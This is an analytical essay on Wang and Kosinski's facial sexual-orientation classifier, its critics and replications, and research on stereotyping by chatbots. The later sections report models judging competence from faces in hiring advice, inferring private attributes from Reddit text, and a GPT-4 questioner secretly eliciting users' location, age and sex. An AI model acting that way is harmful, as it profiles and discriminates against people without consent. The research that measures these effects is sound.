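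In the notes, Kosinski and Wang use the theory mainly to support the classifier. They argue that because a widely accepted theory predicts the differences they found, the classifier was probably responding to real features of faces rather than a flaw in the data. This argument depends on the theory being sound, and Rebecca Jordan-Young, who wrote a book about it, told The New York Times that it was "a mess" with more evidence against it than for it. Also, if the theory is the reason to trust the classifier, the classifier's results are not independent evidence for the theory.

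Several of the differences are also easy to explain without hormones. A baseball cap or a lack of eye make-up fits the theory only if hormones before birth shape tastes in clothes and cosmetics decades later. A simpler explanation is that gay and straight people in the United States follow somewhat different fashions. Kosinski and Wang list three ways a trait and a face can become linked: the trait can affect the face, the face can affect the trait, or something else, such as genes, hormones or environment, can affect both. The photographs alone don't show which of these explains the differences.

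### The limits the researchers accept

Wang and Kosinski acknowledge that they studied only white people in the United States who presented themselves as gay or straight. They think similar results are likely for other ethnic groups, because similar biological and cultural factors probably apply, but they did not test this. They also did not test whether the classifier could identify bisexual people. Some people in the sample may have been bisexual, or may have misstated whom they wanted to meet.

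Wang and Kosinski argue that correcting wrong labels would probably make the classifier more accurate. This would be true if the errors were random, since random errors blur the difference between the groups. It might be false for men who hide that they are gay. Such a man might look for women on a dating site and also avoid any style that people associate with gay men. The classifier would give him a low score, and the study would count that as correct. Correcting his label would lower the measured accuracy.

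The same problem limits what the study shows about privacy. The gay people in it had already disclosed their orientation on a public profile, but the people most at risk from such a tool have not. Wang and Kosinski didn't test whether the classifier would work as well on them.

However, the researchers say they did not try to reach the highest possible accuracy. They used basic tools and low-resolution pictures, and expected that companies or governments with better tools and pictures would get more accurate results. That was reasonable in 2017, though better tools cannot recover information that a face does not contain.

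### The case for publishing

Four days after the first press report, Kosinski (2017), in *A Word from the Coauthor about a Recent Peer-Reviewed Study*, called the paper an "urgent warning" about technology that governments and companies were already using. He said that the study had exposed an existing risk and "played no part in creating it". Dating platforms, photo-sharing sites and government databases already held billions of faces, and strangers could photograph anyone in the street. The researchers believed that companies and governments knew what could be done with these pictures, but that the people in them did not.

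Wang and Kosinski considered withholding their results for fear of enabling the abuse they were warning about. They decided that publication gave abusers no advantage, since the software, pictures and methods were all easy to obtain. Their argument is mostly convincing about technique but less so about motivation, because a published accuracy of 91% might persuade people to try something they would otherwise have dismissed as nonsense.

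Within weeks of Kosinski's 2013 paper on Facebook "Likes", Facebook stopped making Likes public by default, and he and Wang credit the paper with helping to change the policy. Kosinski told The New York Times that he had hoped to raise the alarm again with the new study. Instead, he met with the campus police about death threats, and the advocacy groups GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign called the study "junk science".

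The privacy warning, that a set of ordinary photographs can reveal information about a person's orientation, does not depend on the hormone theory. Kosinski and Wang point out that even if the classifier relied entirely on grooming and fashion, it could still expose people, because many of those choices are unconscious and hard to give up. The warning depends more on how well the classifier works on people who have not come out.

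Kosinski and Wang doubt that privacy law can solve the problem, since hackers and foreign intelligence services will ignore it and few people are willing to cover their faces. They conclude that the safety of gay people will have to depend more on human rights and tolerance than on secrecy. Relying on rights and tolerance offers little protection for now to people in countries where homosexuality is a crime.

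## Did the orientation classifier read facial structure or self-presentation?

The dispute over Wang and Kosinski's study involves three claims, and critics and defenders of the study have often addressed different ones. The signal claim is that the photographs contain enough information about sexual orientation for software to predict it better than chance. The anatomy claim is that this information lies in the fixed structure of the face, such as the width of the jaw. The alternative is that it lies in self-presentation, meaning anything a person or photographer can change, such as make-up, glasses, expression and camera angle. The hormone claim is that hormones before birth caused the differences in anatomy.

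Someone can accept the signal claim and reject the claims about anatomy and hormones, as several of the study's scientific critics did. The privacy warning depends only on the signal claim. The accusation that the study presented a stereotype as biology concerns the other two.

### Seven questions about appearance

In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Google machine learning researchers Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell and Princeton psychologist Todorov made the best-known argument for self-presentation. They noticed that the study's composite faces differed in ways unrelated to bone structure. For example, the composite straight woman seemed to wear eyeshadow, and the composite gay man seemed to wear glasses. They then asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance and habits, along with questions about gender and orientation.

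The survey answers matched the composites. Men attracted only to women were 35% more likely than other men to have a beard, goatee or moustache, and 75% more likely among those under 31. Wang and Kosinski had suggested that gay men might have less facial hair because of low exposure to androgens before birth. But same-sex-attracted men in their forties had as much facial hair as other men, which fits changing fashions better than a lifelong effect of hormones. Gay people also wore glasses more often and were more likely to say they liked how they looked in them. Women under 40 who were attracted only to men wore contact lenses more often than other women, although both groups reported poor eyesight at about the same rate.

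The essay then used the survey to build a crude classifier. Given one lesbian and one straight woman, it guessed that the one who wore eyeshadow was straight, and chose at random if both or neither did. This rule was right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, about make-up, long hair, short hair, coloured lipstick, glasses and outdoor work, raised its accuracy to 70%. Wang and Kosinski's classifier scored 71% for women from a single photograph.

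Height gave only 51% accuracy, even though the lesbians in the survey were about four times as likely as the straight women to be over six feet tall. Only 2% of the lesbians were that tall, so the difference rarely helps to tell a lesbian from a straight woman. The essay's point was that a real physical difference between groups may be nearly useless for prediction, while an ordinary difference in style can be quite informative.

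The 70% figure only partly undermines the anatomy claim. It comes from a survey with 253 lesbian respondents and applies only to women. The essay gives no equivalent for men, for whom the original classifier was more accurate (81%). More importantly, the figure shows that cues of this kind are enough for about 70% accuracy, not that the network used them. The survey results would have been the same if the network had relied entirely on jaw shape. The survey does weaken one argument for the anatomy claim, that only something hidden in the face could explain such accuracy.

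### Camera angle and the shape of a face

Camera angle might explain why gay and straight men's faces seemed to differ in shape, which eyeshadow can't easily do. A camera held below the face makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller. Wang and Kosinski reported the same three features in straight men, compared with gay men. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggested that straight men tend to take selfies from slightly below and straight women from above, with gay people closer to level. The composite faces fit this idea, since the nostrils are more visible in the straight man than in the gay man, and less visible in the straight woman than in the gay woman. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues illustrated the effect with pictures of themselves, but they did not measure the camera angles in the dataset.

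Wang and Kosinski's main defence was that VGG-Face, as a face-matching network, should ignore angle and expression. Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, tested this. A classifier trained on the network's output distinguished happy from neutral faces 92% of the time, and it picked out faces turned to the right without error among 576 test images. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the deep learning course fast.ai, pointed out that the score for happy faces was higher than the orientation classifier's best result. The network's output still contains information about expression and pose, so its original purpose is not a good reason to think the orientation classifier used only anatomy.

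### What the replies rescue

Wang and Kosinski replied to their critics in notes last updated in 2022. Their strongest argument for anatomy is that a classifier could beat chance using only the outline of the face. Make-up and glasses cannot easily change that outline, but a smile, a beard, a change in weight, or the camera's angle and distance can. The result therefore rules out some kinds of self-presentation but does not establish that the remaining signal comes from bone structure.

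They also cited their test on Facebook pictures of gay men as evidence that dating photographs were not unusually revealing. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues answered that the website matters less than who chose the picture, since people select flattering or expressive pictures of themselves on both Facebook and dating sites. They cited an earlier study in which people could identify gay men about 58% of the time from pictures the men had posted, but only 52% of the time from pictures posted by friends.

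The selection of men for the Facebook sample is another problem. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) report in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* that it consisted of about 900 white men who said they were looking for a male partner and had liked at least two pages such as "I love being gay". Men who advertise their orientation through Likes may well do so through their photographs too, so the test gives almost no support to the claim that the classifier read facial structure.

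A third reply is that human judges did no better on the dating pictures than judges in earlier studies had done on standardised laboratory pictures. Wang and Kosinski took this to mean that the dating pictures were not especially revealing, "at least, not to humans". The qualification matters because they argued in the same paper that software can use information that people miss, so human performance can't show that the pictures contained no extra cues for software.

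The best reply is that grooming could expose people just as anatomy could, so the privacy warning still holds. But the source of the signal affects who is at risk. A government could look for the signal in passport photographs if it comes from facial structure. If it comes from style and camera angle, those photographs would reveal much less, and pictures of someone deliberately hiding their orientation might too.

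### Leuner's replication

Two researchers later repeated the study with new photographs. One was John Leuner, whose 2018 master's dissertation at the University of Pretoria, *A Replication Study*, used 20,910 pictures of people from many countries. He trained one model on the output of VGG-Face, as in the original, and another on the distances between points on the face. He trained a third only on pictures blurred into a grid of 25 coloured squares, in which no nose or jaw is recognisable. The table gives the AUC for one picture per person.

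| Information used | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Whole face | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Distances between facial points | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 25 coloured squares | 0.63 | 0.72 |

All three models did better than chance, which supports the claim that the pictures contain a signal of orientation. But the model that used blurred pictures did about as well as the one that used measurements of facial shape, so a classifier can reach that accuracy from colour and brightness. Unlike in the original study, the classifier was more accurate for women than for men, and the outline of the face was among the worst predictors instead of the best. If the outline reflected a universal effect of hormones, it should have remained a better predictor.

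The dataset makes even the signal claim hard to judge from these figures. All the straight people's pictures came from one general dating site, while more than 90% of the gay people's pictures that Leuner downloaded came from two sites for gay men or gay women only. A model could score well by recognising how each site compresses its images or the kind of picture its users prefer. Leuner mentions compression as a possible explanation. He also did not balance the groups by age, country or race, any of which could have helped the models.

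Leuner's tests of self-presentation are weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract states that the models are "invariant to intentional changes" in make-up, eyewear, facial hair and head pose. The evidence is six photographs, two each of the essay's three authors, who had posed once to look stereotypically straight and once to look stereotypically gay. Each model gave the same label to both pictures of a person. Leuner calculated that this would happen by chance once in 512 times, but the calculation treats the three models as independent and assumes that each label was equally likely. A model that called most men straight would often give both pictures of a man the same label. Only one of the three people was a woman, so the make-up test amounts to one pair of pictures. A label can also stay the same when the model's underlying score changes a lot.

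The dissertation found "no strong correlations" between head angle and orientation. The correlation for tilting the head up or down was 0.10 for women and 0.03 for men, and the correlation for leaning it sideways was 0.05 for women and 0.16 for men. These correlations are small, but if the angles follow bell curves of equal width, the sideways lean alone is enough to pick the gay man out of a pair about 59% of the time, compared with 68% for the whole face. Leuner had also removed pictures taken from steep angles before measuring the correlations, as Wang and Kosinski had done, which would tend to make the correlations smaller. In the remaining pictures, straight women favoured higher angles more strongly than gay women did, and gay men favoured them slightly more than straight men did, as the essay predicted.

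The control for facial hair is more convincing. In Leuner's pictures, 57% of straight men and 44% of gay men had facial hair. When he balanced the two groups for it, the AUC for men only fell from 0.68 to 0.67, so facial hair alone doesn't explain the result. Balancing glasses made just as little difference, but gay and straight men in this sample already wore them equally often, so there was almost no difference to remove. Among women the difference was large, with glasses on 20% of gay women and 4% of straight women, but there were too few straight women with glasses to run the test.

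### Dawei Wang's replication

The other replication is more careful. Dawei Wang (not the Wang who co-authored the original study) used pictures of 5,124 men and 10,340 women from a US dating site in *Where Do We Come From?* (2022), a doctoral dissertation at Northwestern University. The gay and straight groups were equal in size and matched by age and number of pictures. The work also appeared as *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022) in the journal that published the original study. Wang thanks Kosinski among the dissertation's editors and reviewers, but its conclusions do not favour Kosinski's interpretation.

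Dawei Wang first repeated the original procedure, then trained new classifiers on pictures with most of the information removed. The table gives the AUC when each person's score is the average over all their pictures, about two per person.

| Information used | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Central half of the picture covered | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Everything covered except a thin border | 0.57 | 0.54 |
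| One average colour for the whole picture | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Twelve measures of expression, pose and glasses | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The result for women was close to the original, but the result for men was well below it, even though most studies of this kind get better results with more than one picture. With five pictures per person, the AUC for men rose to 0.80, compared with 0.91 in the original, but only 202 men had that many.

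A thin border contains almost no face, so the surroundings must differ somewhat between gay and straight people's pictures. But like the eyeshadow survey, the border test shows what a classifier could use, not whether the original classifier used it. Dawei Wang trained a new classifier on each set of covered pictures, so the one given only borders could learn from little besides the surroundings. In Wang and Kosinski's masking test of the original classifier, the background made little difference.

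The twelve measures of expression, pose and glasses also leave much of the classifier's accuracy unexplained, especially for men. They did not include make-up, hair or beards, so self-presentation could explain more than these measures do. Anatomy might account for some of the remainder, but Dawei Wang concluded that dating photographs are unsuitable for studying facial structure.

Dawei Wang's brightness test comes closest to settling a specific dispute, over why straight men's faces looked darker than gay men's in the original composites. Wang and Kosinski had noted that testosterone can darken skin. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues offered outdoor work as a simpler explanation, since the straight men in their survey were 29% more likely to do it. Gelman and colleagues suggested that gay men might edit their pictures more. Dawei Wang measured the face and the background separately. On a scale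 from 0 to 1, gay men's faces were brighter than straight men's by 0.017, and their backgrounds by 0.018. Neither testosterone nor a suntan would affect the background, so lighting, location or editing is a better explanation. Among women, both the face and the background were slightly darker in lesbians' pictures.

Other cues were less consistent across studies. Straight men smiled more than gay men in Dawei Wang's pictures, but gay men had the clearer smiles in Leuner's composites. The shadow of baseball caps appeared in the original composites but not in Leuner's. This variation is what one would expect if classifiers partly learn the habits of a particular group of users, since a fixed anatomical difference should vary less from one website to another.

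Dawei Wang concluded that covering or blurring a face may not keep a person's orientation private. That is true in principle, but an AUC of 0.54 or 0.57 is of little use for identifying any individual's orientation. The figures are more useful as evidence of how many small differences a photograph contains.

Wang and Kosinski cite both replications as successful. Both do support the claim that photos contain a signal of sexual orientation, and they matter more because of doubts about the original data. In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, an anonymous reanalysis that Gelman posted, the AUC fell below 0.57 when the analysts shuffled the released data and repeated the selection of pictures. The researchers had altered that data slightly to protect people's anonymity, and Gelman wrote that he did not know the full story. Dawei Wang's independent sample is better evidence than either the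 disputed data or Leuner's sample from a mixture of websites. It suggests that the signal is real but weaker for men than the famous figures imply.

### Signals that people send on purpose

Gelman and colleagues argued that the search for a purely physical signal misunderstood the subject. "Gaydar" originally meant the ability of gay people to recognise one another through dress, voice, posture, conversation and setting, often while staying inconspicuous to everyone else. Many of these signals were therefore choices made for a particular audience. Cropping out the setting and treating what remains as a neutral face doesn't remove those choices, because people also choose their expressions and eye make-up. Gelman and colleagues called this mistake the fallacy of decontextualized measurement.

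If the classifier read self-presentation, it might work poorly in another country or on a generation with different fashions, because the signals that gay people send depend on the time and place, and on how safe it is to send them. Its accuracy would also partly measure how openly the people in its training data signaled their orientation.

They went too far in writing that the study gave no reason to think that more than half of the people flagged in the general population would be gay. That share depends on the threshold, and in Wang and Kosinski's example of 1,000 men, 23 of the 30 highest-scoring men were gay. But their article also makes the useful suggestion of training the same kind of classifier to separate other pairs of groups, such as users of two straight dating sites, or baseball and football players. If it separated the users of two straight sites with an AUC of 0.65, say,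 then a similar score for gay and straight people would be no reason to suspect a difference in anatomy.

Some critics made the opposite mistake and denied that there was any signal. Greggor Mattson, one of the article's authors, had earlier summed up his response as "AI Can't Tell if You're Gay". Howard called that claim irresponsible, because the study gave at least some sign that AI might be able to tell, and people in countries where being gay is dangerous might rely on the claim.

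### From a difference in faces to hormones

In Calling Bullshit's *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017), Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who teach a university course on misleading uses of data, took the study's accuracy figures as given but argued that neither of its larger conclusions followed from them.

Trained software could beat human judges without detecting anything they missed, because it is much better at combining cues. A person may notice a baseball cap, a clean-shaven chin and a pair of glasses but have little idea how much each should count. Bergstrom and West therefore questioned the conclusion that faces contain information the human brain cannot perceive. They compared the classifier with a computer that beats untrained people at blackjack. Nobody would infer from its wins that the computer can detect marks on the backs of the cards, because untrained people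 bet badly even though they can see the cards perfectly well.

The other conclusion was that the results supported the prenatal hormone theory. Bergstrom and West objected that the study could not have refuted the theory. If the faces had shown no difference, its supporters could have blamed the quality of the photographs, or said that hormones mainly affect behaviour. Evidence supports a theory only to the extent that it is more likely if the theory is true than if it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier like this one had a 90% chance of succeeding if the theory were true and an 80% chance if it were false, because gay and straight people present themselves differently anyway. Someone who initially gave the theory a 50% chance of being true should raise that to only about 53% after the classifier succeeded.

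Even a proven difference in anatomy could have causes other than hormones. The same genes might affect both the face and orientation, or each might be affected by separate genes that people tend to inherit together. Orientation could also influence diet and exercise, which may affect the width of the face.

Bergstrom and West also proposed testing how much the composites exaggerate by randomly dividing all the photographs into two groups and training a classifier to separate them. Any contrast between the faces the classifier ranked highest and lowest would come from choosing extremes.

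An article in The Conversation questioned the idea of gender atypicality. Calling a lesbian's lack of eye make-up "masculine" means treating straight women's grooming as the standard for all women. By the same reasoning, if straight black men tended to have shorter hair than straight white men, one could call black men atypical for their gender, which would be absurd. This objection is strong for grooming but weaker for bone structure, because the average differences between men and women provide a standard that doesn't depend on fashion.

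Researchers introduce the stereotype when they attribute a difference in style to an inborn reversal of gender. *Aesthetic as genetic* (Vasilovsky, 2018) describes this explanation as the usual interpretation of gaydar research. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues trace the idea to the nineteenth-century theory of "sexual inversion", which held that gay people had the nature of the other sex.

### The charge of physiognomy

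The essay also accused the study of reviving physiognomy. Physiognomists claimed that fixed facial features revealed a person's character, and they often used this idea to support racism. The essay's authors had already criticised a 2016 paper from China that claimed to identify "criminals" from identity photographs with nearly 90% accuracy. They saw Kosinski's predictions that software would soon infer intelligence and criminal inclinations from faces as further examples of physiognomy.

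Wang and Kosinski agreed that physiognomy rested on superstition and racist theories, but said that a badly supported claim can still be true. They added that people judge traits from faces slightly better than chance, and took this as support for the physiognomists' main claim that the face shows character to some extent.

The first part of the reply is right, since the history of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. The second part treats a photograph of a face as if it were the face itself. If people do better than chance because they notice eyeshadow, a tilted head or a brightly lit room, they have learned something about the person, but not from the features physiognomists had in mind. The charge is therefore fair against the anatomy claim, which the study presented without adequate evidence, but not against the signal claim. The critics also didn't deny that orientation has biological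 roots. Their essay says there is ample evidence that it runs deeper than a lifestyle, and they expect researchers to eventually find reliable physical correlates.

### What standardised photographs can show

Controlled photographs can remove most self-presentation, and Kosinski later used them to study political rather than sexual orientation. For *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images of Expressionless Faces*, Michal Kosinski, Poruz Khambatta and Yilun Wang (2024) photographed 591 people in a laboratory. Participants removed make-up and jewellery, shaved off facial hair, pulled back their hair and faced the camera with a neutral expression. The software's predictions had a correlation of 0.22 with participants' political views after adjustment for age, gender and ethnicity. Human raters did about as well, at 0.21.

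A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in political views. If the scores follow a bell curve and the participants are split into a more liberal and a more conservative half, this correlation corresponds to correctly identifying the more conservative person in a random pair, one from each half, about 60% of the time. Kosinski's earlier study of political orientation, which used pictures from Facebook and dating sites, reached over 70%. The gap can't be attributed entirely to self-presentation, because the earlier study had far more pictures to learn from and its headline figure did not adjust for age, gender and ethnicity.

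The laboratory result is evidence that classifiers of this kind can detect more than style, though the signal may be modest once most of the style is removed. The remaining signal isn't necessarily inborn. For example, conservatives tended to have larger lower faces, which could partly reflect body weight. The result is also about politics, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of orientation.

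The evidence on judging orientation from controlled pictures comes mostly from human judges, and it conflicts. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite several studies in which people did no better than chance when pose, lighting, glasses and make-up were controlled. *Evidence for the absence of stimulus quality differences* counts roughly 22 articles since 2007 in which people beat chance from photographs of faces or parts of faces. Gelman and colleagues discuss an experiment in which 24 students judging 400 faces without make-up, glasses, facial hair or visible hair were right 60% of the time, but they point out that the pictures still varied in expression. A count of published articles is also weak evidence, since studies that find nothing are harder to publish.

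### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive test would use two kinds of picture of the same people. Researchers would recruit gay, bisexual and straight volunteers somewhere other than a dating site, and match the groups for age, ethnicity and body weight. They would collect pictures the volunteers had posted of themselves, then photograph everyone in the laboratory under the conditions of the political study, with the camera at a fixed height and distance. They would also take three-dimensional scans, which Bergstrom and West considered essential, because a scan records the size of a jaw directly, without distortion from the camera angle.

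The researchers would then train one classifier on the posted pictures and another on the laboratory pictures, and test each on both kinds, using people who were not in its training data. If the classifiers rely on self-presentation, they should do well on posted pictures but fall to an AUC of about 0.5, or chance, on laboratory ones. If they rely on anatomy, they should do about equally well on both, and measurements from the scans should also predict orientation. A result in between, such as 0.70 on posted pictures and 0.55 on laboratory ones, would give a rough idea of how much each contributes. Detecting an AUC as low as 0.55 reliably would take roughly 500 gay and 500 straight people of each gender, so the study would be large but possible.

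Even if the scans showed a clear difference, testing the hormone claim would require a separate study that measured people's hormones before birth and recorded their faces and orientation as adults. The photographic experiment could be done much sooner, but it would create a collection of standardised faces labelled by orientation. If the anatomy claim turned out to be true, a hostile government could use that collection to search its passport records, so the researchers would have to decide before starting who could ever have access to it.

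## Do today's general-purpose models stereotype people from faces, names and writing?

Wang and Kosinski had to train a classifier on thousands of labelled faces before it could guess anyone's sexual orientation. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude were not designed to classify people, but when asked, they can often guess without further training what sort of person appears in a photograph or wrote a few paragraphs. They may also guess without being asked and adjust their answers to fit the guess.

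### Knowing, guessing and acting

Models learn a lot about groups from their training data, and much of it is useful. Learning that miso soup is popular in Japan, for example, is harmless. A model goes further when it treats a user's liking for miso soup as a sign that the user is Asian, and further still when it then recommends different books or neighbourhoods to that user.

A model can guess someone's identity without stereotyping them, and it can hold a stereotype without treating them differently. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Morehouse and colleagues in which GPT-4 had learned biased associations, but these had little effect on tasks such as evaluating cover letters. Finding an association inside a model therefore doesn't show that the model treats people unfairly. A fair-sounding answer also doesn't show that the model made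 no guess about the person's identity.

### Judging character from a face

In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) ran 13 experiments with nearly 8,000 trials on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In each trial, a model saw two faces and had to choose one.

Most of the faces were computer-generated. Earlier researchers had asked people to rate many faces, worked out which features made a face look competent or trustworthy, and altered ten base faces to strengthen or weaken those features. The two faces in a pair differed by two, four or six standard deviations (a measure of how much faces typically vary). Lehr and colleagues asked which person was more competent, or more incompetent, and reversed the order of the faces in half the trials.

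They also asked the models for advice on whom to hire as president of a large Midwestern university, whose technology start-up to invest in, and who should manage a retirement portfolio. The table shows the share of trials in which each model favoured the face that people tend to rate as more competent, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Competence, all pairs | Decisions, all pairs | Decisions, most similar pairs |
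|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 75.2% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7% | 87.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0% | 89.4% | 69.5% |

When advising on decisions, the three newer models followed the faces more closely than GPT-4o did. GPT-5 did so even for the most similar pairs, where GPT-4o was at chance. Stronger models have come out since and may behave differently, but this comparison gives no reason to expect the problem to fade as models improve.

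Lehr and colleagues also asked GPT-4o which of two people was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking or to run a Ponzi scheme. It chose the less trustworthy-looking face 68.7% of the time, and 91.1% of the time for the pairs that differed most. The researchers did not ask the other three models these questions.

None of these faces belonged to a real person, so no answer could have been correct, and a fair model would have refused or chosen at random. But the models saw no CV, references or business plan, and the prompts told them to rely on their instincts if they were uncertain. The experiments show that a face can settle a decision when there is no other evidence, but not how much it would count beside a good CV.

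The models in these experiments judged character without first assigning anyone to a demographic group. Group stereotypes could still affect their judgments, because people tend to see the competent-looking faces as more masculine. A model that prefers such faces might favour men without mentioning gender. Lehr and colleagues suggest testing this with faces that differ in gender and ethnicity.

Attractiveness has a similar effect. *Beauty and the Bias* gave seven openly available models pictures of 462 people, each with and without a beauty filter, to vary attractiveness while keeping the person the same. Attractiveness affected the models' decisions in 86.2% of 91 scenarios on average, though this figure doesn't measure how large the effects were.

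### Comparing the models with people

Lehr and colleagues estimated that people would choose the expected face as more competent about 63% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. Nobody had given people the same task, so the estimate uses a standard formula to convert people's nine-point ratings of the faces in an earlier study into choices between pairs.

As a check, GPT-4o rated some of the faces 50 times each on the same scale. The features that Lehr and colleagues varied explained 81% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings but less than 4% of the variation in people's ratings.

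This gap probably exaggerates the difference in prejudice. People disagree about which faces look competent, which moves the human figures towards chance, while one model rating the same face 50 times gives mostly consistent ratings. People also often rated the most extreme faces as less competent than more moderate ones, whereas GPT-4o rated the extreme ones highest. Lehr and colleagues accept that the model's greater uniformity might explain some of the gap.

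But uniformity could itself cause harm. A candidate whose face puts off one recruiter may appeal to the next, but a model would apply the same bias at every employer that used it.

### How a chatbot learns to read faces

Lehr and colleagues think the models most likely learned these impressions from language, because people's descriptions of others reflect how those people look. GPT-4o could not identify the test faces or where they came from, so it probably had not memorised their ratings. It was also less consistent when two faces were similar, as expected if it had learned a general scale instead of a list of faces.

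To test whether the scale was general, the researchers showed GPT-4o pairs of rhesus macaques that people had rated as nice or mean. It chose the nicer-looking monkey as more trustworthy in 66% of 150 trials. The result is suggestive, but the trials used only ten monkeys, so one or two distinctive animals could account for much of it. The reported probability of getting such a result by chance, about one in ten thousand, was calculated as if repeated answers about the same pictures were independent.

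Captions are another possible source. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (2024) studied CLIP models, which learn by matching pictures to text from the web. The models' impressions of faces resembled people's, most closely for visible qualities that a society broadly agrees on, such as age and happiness. For most attributes, the models trained on the largest dataset came closest to human impressions. If people caption pictures of confident-looking men with words like "leader", a model can learn the association from those pairs. Language may also contribute, but the case that it is the main source looks weak.

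### Guessing who wrote a text

Writing can reveal more about a person than a face does, because people mention things without thinking about what they give away. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

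The study used 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users. Its authors read each user's comments and labelled whatever they could infer about eight attributes, including age, sex, income and location. They kept the 1,066 labels they were at least fairly certain of, then asked nine models to infer the same attributes. GPT-4 did best, matching the label with its first guess 85.5% of the time and with one of its first three guesses 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%).

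The labelling took about 112 hours. Staab and colleagues estimated that a model could do the same work for about 1/100 of the cost and in 1/240 of the time, so a stalker or an advertiser could profile thousands of people instead of one.

The researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and tested only the attributes that a careful reader could infer. The results therefore don't show that GPT-4 could have identified 85% of attributes for any Reddit user. About a quarter of the original labels were in the easiest category, where the writer had usually more or less stated the answer.

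The labels are also other people's guesses. If a user wrote about car repairs and both the researcher and GPT-4 assumed a man, the guess would count as correct even if the user was a woman. Such a test can't detect a stereotype that the model and the researcher share. The hook turn, by contrast, is real evidence about where a person drives. High accuracy could come from either kind of cue, and the overall score doesn't separate them.

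Removing the obvious details from the comments only partly prevented GPT-4 from inferring personal attributes. Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to replace names, places, ages, dates and similar details with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Across the five attributes the tool covered, accuracy fell by 41 points for the easiest labels but by only 14 for medium-difficulty labels, which depended more on context and wording. The drop was smallest for the hardest labels, at under 8 points, but those percentages seem to be based on only 13 labels, so a single changed answer would account for the whole drop.

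A chatbot could also draw out such details. In 224 simulated conversations, Staab and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4 secretly try to learn where a user lived, their age and their sex. Other copies played the users and had instructions not to reveal these things. The questioner was right 59% of the time. Real users might have been more careful or more talkative.

These results describe models from 2023 and are best read as a lower limit on what the technology can do, since later models know more and reason better. Researchers continue to find new ways to get the same information. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) extends this kind of inference to the decisions of a newer system, Jev, and cites work that recovered private information from the stored memories of AI agents.

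### When a hobby overrides what the user said

A chatbot may form a profile of a user during ordinary use, without an attacker asking for one. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) call this implicit personalisation and trace how a cue leads the model to make a guess about the user and then change its answer.

The researchers built 14,000 short conversations from templates. The simulated user either gave no personal details or stated one, such as being 16 years old. Over six further turns, the user asked about food, drinks, hobbies or what friends joked about. Some topics were neutral, such as bread, and others matched a stereotype, such as beer for men or going to the mall for teenagers. The models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, all small and openly available, which allowed the researchers to examine their internal workings.

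When the user simply asked "What is my race?", stereotyped topics had almost no effect, and the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers. To check whether the models had inferred a race without stating it, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers. For Gemma, the probe predicted "Asian" after 7.4% of neutral conversations and 98.8% of conversations about stereotypically Asian topics. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%.

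One weakness of the probe is that the researchers added the words "I think the race of this user is" to the conversation before each reading, which invites the model to guess. The readings show what the model would assume if it had to assume something, but it may not have assumed anything during the conversation itself. The probes for Llama and Gemma also drifted towards "child" in conversations that gave no hint of age, so some of the readings have little to do with stereotypes.

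Changes in a model's answers are better evidence of stereotyping. The researchers gave Llama a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, then asked it for a story about the user attending a festival from "my culture". Llama described Korean street food and K-pop instead of asking which culture the user meant. Such effects were significant for only some groups and models. The study also filled every turn of a conversation with stereotyped topics, which few real users would do.

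The clearest cases of stereotyping came when users stated their group but the model relied on stereotypes about the topics they raised instead. For example, someone might introduce himself as a man and then ask about clothing design. Stating a group usually weakened the effect of the topics, as it should, but did not always remove it. The probe found the wrong gender in Llama up to 38.6% of the time. In Gemma, the topics outweighed the introduction for several groups, including white and non-binary users. Gemma's answers to indirect questions, such as requests for advice, also mentioned the stereotyped gender more often, by between 8 and 26 percentage points.

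Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected this by adjusting the models' internal numbers towards the group that the user had named. The method failed for users who had not named a group. Pushing the models towards "no information" generally made their answers to indirect questions mention the stereotyped group even more often. Correcting a wrong guess seems easier than stopping a model from guessing, at least in these small models from before 2025.

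### What a name changes

The most extensive evidence on real requests comes from OpenAI, where Eloundou and colleagues studied whether ChatGPT gave different answers to people with different names. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, because the user had entered it or the memory feature had saved it.

The researchers took the first message from each of about 1.1 million real chats and had OpenAI's models answer it again as if the user had a different name. They compared names typical of women and men, and of Asian, Black, Hispanic and white Americans. There were millions of answers, too many for people to read, so they used GPT-4o to judge whether a pair of answers reflected a harmful stereotype.

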